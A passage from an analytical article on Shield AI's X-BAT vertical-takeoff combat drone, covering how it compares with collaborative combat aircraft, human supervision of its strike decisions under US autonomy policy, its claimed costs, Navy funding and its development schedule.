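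| | X-BAT | YFQ-42A | YFQ-44A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | None, but needs a trailer | Needed | Needed, though a short one may do |
| Engine | F110 fighter engine with afterburner | One small jet engine | One business-jet engine |
| Speed | Mach 0.80 cruise, dash speed undisclosed | Subsonic | Up to Mach 0.95, as advertised for the original design |
| Combat radius | 1,000 nautical miles | More than 700 nautical miles | More than 700 nautical miles |
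| Sensors | Enough to find targets alone, details undisclosed | Few details public | Few details public |
| Crewed fighter | Optional | Central to the concept | Central to the concept |
| Flight status, December 2026 | Not yet flown untethered | Flying since August 2025 | Flying since October 2025 |

The two aircraft differ most in their engines. The X-BAT's F110 produces about seven times the thrust of the YFQ-44A's engine because it has to lift the aircraft vertically. Their runway needs differ less than they appear to. Military Periscope's *Anduril’s FQ-44 Advances to Production for the Air Force’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) mentions short-field takeoff and landing, so the YFQ-44A might still fly from the undamaged part of a cratered runway.

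Harris told TWZ that the X-BAT was "much faster" than the Increment 1 designs. The public figures make this doubtful for the YFQ-44A, which Anduril developed from Fury, a design with an advertised top speed of Mach 0.95. But top speeds and cruise speeds aren't directly comparable, and Harris could still be right, depending on the X-BAT's undisclosed dash speed.

Sensors matter more when an aircraft flies alone. Harris said that Increment 1 aircraft depend on a crewed "quarterback" for command and some other functions, whereas the X-BAT has the space and electrical power to carry what it needs to hunt by itself. It would have both active sensors, such as radar, and passive ones that only receive. Radar transmissions can reveal the aircraft that sends them. A CCA can stay silent and use data from a fighter's radar, but a lone X-BAT has to choose between transmitting and relying on its passive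 sensors.

CCAs depend on a fighter partly because of how the Air Force plans to use them. In the YFQ-42A's test with Collins's software, a person on the ground directed the jet. Better software might therefore let later CCAs work farther from any fighter, but it could not give them the X-BAT's electrical power.

### Whether to call it a CCA

In 2025 the press mostly treated the X-BAT as a CCA. Tirpak called it a new kind of CCA in his headline, and Breaking Defense called it a loyal wingman, an older name for the same idea. Harris encouraged this by comparing the jet's price and stealth with those of "other CCAs". When Tirpak's magazine asked whether Shield AI would compete for the programme's second batch, Harris said only that talks with customers were going well. By June 2026 the company had changed its approach, and Aviation Week ran the headline *Shield AI Distances X-Bat From CCA Market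 Segment*.

The X-BAT can do a CCA's job because it is uncrewed, it can fly with crewed fighters, and Shield AI is already developing Hivemind for that role. But Shield AI designed the jet to work without crewed fighters and gave it an engine and range that an escort would not need. Harris called it a "standalone autonomous fighter jet". The older term "uncrewed combat air vehicle", which covers armed drones that fight independently, fits the design better than CCA.

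Whether that description fits the X-BAT depends on its Hivemind software. If Hivemind can manage only supervised missions when the jet enters service, air forces will have to use the X-BAT much like a collaborative combat aircraft, though it would still be able to operate without a runway.

### Who decides to fire

Harris said Shield AI believes a human should be "on-the-loop" for an offensive decision to kill, which means the person supervises and can intervene. A person in the loop would have to approve each attack. Harris gave TWZ three scenarios in which the human's role differs.

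In the first, a commander assigns the X-BAT a box of sky to defend, perhaps near an aircraft carrier, and the jet shoots at anything hostile that enters. Harris compared this to Phalanx, the automatic gun that protects Navy ships from missiles, and thought it would be uncontroversial. But Phalanx defends its own ship at short range, and sailors aboard can switch it off, while the X-BAT's box could be far from any operator. The jet would carry equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by their coded replies, but a missing reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado whose identification equipment had probably failed, killing both crew members.

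In the second scenario, an attack, the operator tells the X-BAT to look for a certain target in a certain area and authorises it to strike if two "phenomenologies", or independent kinds of evidence, confirm the target. These might be a radar image and a heat signature, and one could come from another aircraft. If each method wrongly confirmed one target in 100 and the errors were unrelated, both would wrongly confirm the same target only once in 10,000. An enemy would try to make both methods fail together, for example with a decoy that has the right shape and a heater inside.

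In the third, the X-BAT jams enemy radar or acts as a sensor. It gives a human a "menu of options" and does not itself decide whether to fire.

Harris's position is hardest to maintain when the radio link fails, because nobody can supervise or stop an aircraft they cannot reach. If an X-BAT then carries out the second scenario, the only human decision is the order given before contact was lost. Shield AI could avoid this by barring offensive attacks without a link, but that would give up much of what is supposed to set the jet apart.

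### What US policy allows

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a human in the loop for decisions to fire, although TWZ's interviewer suggested to Harris that current rules do. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. The policy allows such weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

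The directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from that review, including those, such as Phalanx, that protect a crewed ship or base from sudden attack. An X-BAT patrolling at a distance from the carrier may not qualify, so even Harris's uncontroversial case could need senior approval.

The attack scenario is harder to classify. If an operator picks a particular ship and the jet only finds it again, the weapon is arguably semi-autonomous, because a human selected the target. If the order is to attack any ship of a certain type, the software does more of the selecting. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse these categories, and argues for tightening the definitions. Bondar and Mande would widen them to include any software whose actions can lead to a kill. That could also cover the X-BAT's support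 role, since the options the jet offers might shape another aircraft's attack.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the department appears not to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum also calls for AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor the results and correct them, which is difficult when a jet is out of contact.

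Congress may put the existing standard of appropriate human judgment into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its draft defence bill for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". For the X-BAT, much would depend on whether officials decide that an order given hours earlier meets these requirements.

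## What it would cost, who is paying and when it is due

An X-BAT that carries on after losing contact may not come back, so commanders will use it that way only if they can afford to lose it. At the unveiling, Shield AI called the jet "attritable", defence jargon for cheap enough to lose. The company has made separate claims about the price per aircraft, the running cost and the development cost, which press accounts often mix up.

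### The price of one aircraft

The X-BAT's cost is usually given as $27 million. The Washington Times (2025) printed that figure two days after the unveiling, and Shield AI was still using it in August 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Navy Invests in Shield’s Vertical-Takeoff Drone; Air Force Holds Off*.

Harris told TWZ that the X-BAT would cost the same as other CCAs. When the interviewer suggested $20 million to $30 million for the Air Force's first batch, he placed the jet "in the middle of the CCA range" but gave no dollar figure, because the price depends on the sensors and other equipment each buyer installs. The company has not said which equipment the $27 million covers. A jet that hunts alone needs better sensors than an escort, so a version that can do what the company claims may cost more than the advertised price.

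The only other figure from 2026 is rough, but it is higher than $27 million. Landes reported in April, in *Shield AI’s X-BAT Fighter Drone Gets a Dramatic Redesign*, that 10 to 20 X-BATs would cost as much as one B-21, the Air Force's new stealth bomber. The Air Force has put the B-21 at about $690 million in 2022 dollars, which would make each X-BAT $35 million to $70 million. At $27 million each, about 25 X-BATs would cost as much as one B-21. Landes's comparison deserves little weight because the article doesn't explain it and at one point calls the jet the "X-59".

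It is also surprising that the X-BAT is expected to cost no more than a CCA, since its engine is much more powerful. Harris says this is possible because the structure is conventional and the company can reuse old engines. He told DefenseScoop that Shield AI could "lightly refurb" them, mainly to avoid the wait for new ones. Used engines should save money too, but air forces are still flying many of the F110s, and a factory building 150 jets a year would need a lot of them.

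Air & Space Forces Magazine warned that the price "could very well change" during development and production. Haye Kesteloo wrote in DroneXL (2026) that price targets "are never more confident than before first flight". This scepticism seems right, because Shield AI has built one aircraft and cannot yet know what the jet will cost to build in quantity.

Trailers are a further expense. Shield AI has not published their price or said whether the $27 million includes one. Three trailers per jet would add 11% to the jet's price if each cost $1 million, or a third if each cost $3 million.

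### A tenth of the cost of a fighter?

Shield AI said at the unveiling that the X-BAT's purchase price and lifetime cost would both be an order of magnitude (about ten times) lower than those of fifth-generation stealth fighters such as the F-35. The claim about the purchase price is wrong. TechEBlog's *Shield AI X-BAT Unmanned Fighter Jet Drone* puts the F-35 at more than $100 million, which is about right once the engine is included. At $27 million, an X-BAT would cost about a quarter as much.

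DroneXL (2025) repeated the claim that the X-BAT would cost about a tenth as much as a crewed fighter. It also cited an estimate by Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, that a CCA should cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter, and concluded that the X-BAT was on target. The two figures conflict, and the published prices are much closer to a third.

The lifetime claim is harder to test. Harris told TWZ that the X-BAT would have a tenth of a fifth-generation jet's life-cycle cost, and that the company was aiming for a tenth of the operating cost. Much of the saving would come from training. Fighter pilots have to fly regularly to keep their skills, but software doesn't, and its operators can practise in simulators. Brandon Tseng told Newdick and Seck that Navy training would concentrate on how to use the jet in combat, not how to fly it. But Harris said that services would want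 to fly the X-BAT "a lot" in real exercises, and every flight burns fuel and adds wear to a fighter engine.

The X-BAT's airframe is supposed to last 10 years, while an F-35 should last about 30. The table below shows how much this difference affects cost. For the F-35A, it uses an estimate of about $6.6 million a year per aircraft for operation and maintenance, published in 2024 by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. For the X-BAT, it assumes that the company's price and its claimed tenfold saving on operating costs are correct.

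| | F-35A | X-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $100 million | $27 million |
| Service life | 30 years | 10 years |
| Running cost per year | $6.6 million | $0.66 million |
| Total over the aircraft's life | $298 million | $34 million |
| Total per year of service | $9.9 million | $3.4 million |

One X-BAT costs about a ninth as much over its whole life as one F-35, which is close to Harris's claim. But an F-35 serves for 30 years and an X-BAT for 10, so an air force would have to buy three X-BATs in succession to cover the same period, at about a third of the F-35's cost. That is still a large saving, and an X-BAT that spends most of its time in storage might last longer than 10 years. Shield AI has not shown how it reached its figure, so it is only a guess that the company compared whole-life costs.

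### Who is paying for development

Shield AI said in October 2025 that the X-BAT would need about $1 billion to become "operationally capable", according to Bloomberg Law's *Shield AI Debuts Plans for New AI-Powered Fighter Jet* (2025). That is more than three times the company's revenue for that year. A team of 500 engineers from Shield AI and its suppliers is working on the test aircraft. If each costs $300,000 a year, a plausible figure for American aerospace, the team costs $150 million a year, or $450 million over three years. So $1 billion looks possible if the work goes roughly to plan, but at that rate each year of delay would add $150 million for the team alone.

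Shield AI raised much of its money in March 2026, when it took in $2 billion. Cushman, in *Shield AI raises USD2 billion, acquires Aechelon Technology*, reports that $1.5 billion was investment that valued the company at $12.7 billion, and $500 million was preferred equity, which pays a fixed return. Some of this will go to the X-BAT, but Shield AI has not disclosed how much. The rest has to cover buying Aechelon, whose software simulates missions, and the computing needed to train Hivemind.

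The US government's contribution came in two parts. On 13 August 2026 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon agency that looks for new commercial technology, announced $50 million. In October the Navy added $150 million to an existing "Other Transaction" agreement, a type of contract that avoids many of the usual procurement rules. Shield AI promised to match both sums, bringing the announced total to $400 million, 40% of the $1 billion.

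Most of the government's $200 million comes from outside the Navy, although headlines described the October money as the Navy's. Naval Today's *US Navy allocates $150M to advance X-BAT VTOL fighter* (2026) traces the $150 million to the Pentagon's Defense Exportability Features programme, which pays companies to prepare weapons for foreign sale early in their design, for example by protecting sensitive technology. The Navy signed the agreement, but the money came from a Pentagon office that wants to export the jet. The only sum announced from the Navy and DIU themselves is the $50 million from August.

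The money pays for development, and the Navy has not committed to buying any production X-BATs. At the advertised price, $200 million would buy seven jets. Shield AI has suggested a fleet of hundreds to low thousands, according to Fox and Lion's *Shield AI X-BAT Drone Targets U.S. Navy Capability by 2029* (2026), a summary of TWZ's reporting. A thousand jets would cost $27 billion, not including trailers.

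### What the Navy wants

The Navy is paying through Runway Independent Maritime Expeditionary Strike (RIMES), an effort that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) opened to bidders in February 2026. A destroyer carries a fixed number of long-range missiles and cannot easily reload them at sea. The alternatives are aircraft that need runways or large flight decks, which DIU described as "vulnerable, limited or in high demand" in a notice quoted by Military Times (2026). A reusable drone could let an ordinary warship keep attacking after its missiles run out.

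Breaking Defense's *DIU, Navy seek long-range drones for maritime strikes* (2026) lists the main requirements for the drone. It must deliver 1,000-pound-class weapons and either fly 1,400 nautical miles one way with its payload or have a combat radius of 600 nautical miles. It must also be cost-effective and need little equipment for launch and recovery. Bidders had to be ready for serious prototyping within a year of winning a contract. DIU also wanted the drone to work from ships without large flight decks, such as Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, but ranked this as secondary.

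On paper, the X-BAT easily meets DIU's range and weapons requirements. DIU's figures also suggest a more realistic combat radius than the advertised 1,000 nautical miles. They pair a radius of 600 nautical miles with a total range of 1,400, which leaves 200 in reserve after the return trip. The same proportion would give the X-BAT a radius of about 860 nautical miles, still well above DIU's requirement.

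It is less certain that the X-BAT could operate from destroyers. J.J. Cummings, a former captain of the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford who now leads Shield AI's work on Navy missions, said in October that the jet could operate from carriers, amphibious assault ships and expeditionary sea bases, which all have large decks. He did not mention destroyers. A destroyer has a helicopter deck, but the crew would need room for the trailer and the exhaust, and for a second jet to land if two were in the air. An X-BAT that worked only from large ships could still be useful to the Navy, but it would not solve the problem that led DIU to start RIMES.

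The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Pursues a Carrier-Free Unmanned Strike Aircraft for the Navy* quotes DIU's director, Owen West, as wanting to "dramatically lower our cost-per kill". The X-BAT might do this by replacing Tomahawk cruise missiles, which cost about $2 million each and can be used only once. If it dropped two guided bombs per mission, each costing tens of thousands of dollars and replacing one Tomahawk, it would save roughly $4 million a mission. It would then have to survive at least seven missions on average to recover its purchase price, and more once fuel, crews and trailers are counted. To drop the bombs, it would also have to get much closer to the target's defences than a ship firing Tomahawks does.

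The X-BAT's competition includes Atlas, a hybrid-electric drone that Mach Industries is developing with the engine company Whisper Aero. Mach announced a RIMES contract for Atlas in June 2026. In Breaking Defense's *Mach Industries wins DIU contract for maritime, long-range strike drone*, Mach said Atlas would need less than half the thrust-to-weight ratio required for vertical flight and could use rough helicopter landing zones. DIU then confirmed that Shield AI and the drone maker AeroVironment also had contracts, but did not say what they were worth.

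Atlas does not have to balance on its exhaust, which is the hardest part of the X-BAT's design. Mach also expects it to be quiet and to use little fuel. It would probably be slower than the X-BAT, though, and DIU wants a cruise speed comparable to existing long-range strike methods. Mach still has to show that Atlas can land on something as small as a destroyer, and neither company has yet shown that its aircraft solves the basing problem.

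### Why the Air Force is waiting

The US Air Force buys Shield AI's software but has not funded the X-BAT. Air & Space Forces Magazine asked two people about this: retired General Mike Holmes, who used to run the service's fighter force, and Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, a think tank that belongs to the same association as the magazine. Both know the Air Force well but do not speak for it.

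They think the jet makes more sense for the Navy because warships already carry the fuel and munitions that the Air Force would have to deliver to each hidden site. Holmes still thinks the jet could be a useful addition to large bases, since it would give an enemy more targets to find.

They also object to the cost. The Air Force is already paying for CCAs, the F-47 fighter, the B-21 and the Sentinel nuclear missile, and it is still working out how to use the CCAs. Penney advised the Air Force to let the Navy and DIU pay for development, and to buy the X-BAT later if it performs well. This is sensible for the Air Force, which loses little by waiting. But it means Shield AI's largest potential American customer may not order until the jet has flown for some time, which would make it harder to fill a factory in 2029.

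### Foreign buyers and the factory

Shield AI wants to sell the X-BAT to all four of the larger US services. In Shephard Media's *Fifth-gen capability without the cost*, Harris said it would also appeal to foreign air forces, armies and navies with limited budgets. The company was courting European buyers by July 2026, when Aviation Week reported on its "Europe push". Cook (2026) writes in *Shield AI lands $150M Navy contract to advance AI-piloted fighter jet* that the Pentagon's export money should help the company sell to NATO allies. Shield AI has not announced a foreign order.

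Harris told TWZ that foreign buyers generally want longer-lasting airframes than American buyers do, and even 10 years is short for countries that keep fighters for decades. But the X-BAT should be able to run other companies' software as well as Hivemind, which might suit a government that does not want an American company to control how its jets behave.

Shield AI has secured a site south of Seattle for its factory and intends to build 150 jets a year. At $27 million each, they would bring in about $4 billion a year, more than 13 times the company's 2025 revenue. Shield AI already makes 200 V-BATs a year near Dallas, according to Sacra, an investment research firm, but those are much simpler aircraft.

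Anduril, which already has an Air Force production contract, first aims to build about 50 aircraft a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins*. It hopes to reach 150 a year later but did not have orders for that many. Shield AI is also planning for 150 a year, but it has no production order. One year's output at that rate would roughly equal the number of CCAs the Air Force wants by the end of the decade.

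The factory will also come too late to help much with the 2028 revenue target Fortune reported. If production starts in 2029, the X-BAT can bring in development money or early payments by 2028, but hardly any income from finished jets.

### The schedule

The table compares the dates Shield AI gave in October 2025 with its position in early December 2026. Early operational capability is when a military service can first use a limited number of aircraft for real missions.

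| Milestone | Date given in October 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First vertical flights | Second half of 2026, possibly autumn | Tethered tests next, free flight in February or March 2027 |
| Full mission demonstrations | 2028 | No new date; tests of different versions through 2027 and 2028 |
| Ready for military use | 2028 | Early operational capability in 2029 |
| Production | 2029 | Production increase to begin in 2029 |

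The company kept its 2026 flight date until late in the year. A spokeswoman had said "as early as fall 2026" in Defense Daily's *Flight Debut for Shield AI X-BAT Could Come Next Fall*. By April the target was the end of the year, and in early November Aviation Week's *Shield AI’s X-Bat Moves Toward First Flight* still reported that plan. About five weeks later, Tseng gave the new date for untethered flight. A tethered hover before January would let the company say it had begun vertical testing on time, but most people had expected the aircraft to fly without being attached to a crane.

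The change in the date for military use matters more than the slip of a few months, which is minor for a new combat jet. Bloomberg Law reported in 2025 that Shield AI aimed to have the jet ready for operations in 2028. The goal is now a limited capability in 2029. That looks like a delay of at least a year, unless the company meant something less demanding by "ready" in 2025.

Even the later date is optimistic. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Doubles Down On X-BAT VTOL ‘Fighter’ Drone Development*, called the timeline "extremely ambitious" in October. Newdick and Seck made a similar point in December, noting that the jet had yet to demonstrate vertical flight without a tether. If it flies freely in March 2027, Shield AI will have less than three years to reach early operational capability by the end of 2029. The Marine Corps declared the F-35B, which also lands vertically, ready for combat in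 July 2015, seven years after its first flight in June 2008, and the F-22 took about eight years.

Those comparisons are somewhat unfair to the X-BAT. Crewed jets need more safety testing, and the Marines declared a whole squadron ready, which is more than an early capability requires. The Air Force's new CCAs have moved much faster. Anduril's YFQ-44A went from first flight to a production order in eight months, but it takes off from a runway, and the Air Force already had a funded programme to buy it. The X-BAT has neither advantage, so it will probably move faster than the crewed jets but more slowly than the YFQ-44A.

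Penney doubts the landing in particular. She told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the wings would act as a sail, and that landing reliably in winds above about two knots would be "an amazing technical feat". Two knots is surely an exaggeration. If the jet presented 400 square feet to a steady 20-knot wind, the wind would push it with roughly 650 pounds of force, which a 15,600-pound aircraft could balance by leaning two or three degrees. Gusts are the real difficulty, because the nozzle must move fast enough to counter them. Kesteloo similarly thinks the last ten feet of each landing, on a moving deck in sea wind, will decide whether the concept works. Penney also thinks that software for complex missions is much harder than most people realise.

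Shield AI responds that it finds problems early by testing often and by working on the aircraft, its mission equipment, its use on ships and its production at the same time. Tseng compares the approach to SpaceX's development of its Starship rocket. This is a good way to learn quickly, but if Shield AI is still testing different versions at the end of 2028, it will have only months to settle the design before it increases production. The F-35 programme built jets before testing was complete and had to spend more than $1 billion modifying early aircraft. Shield AI could reduce the risk of such modifications by building slowly at first, though the early jets would then probably cost more than $27 million each.
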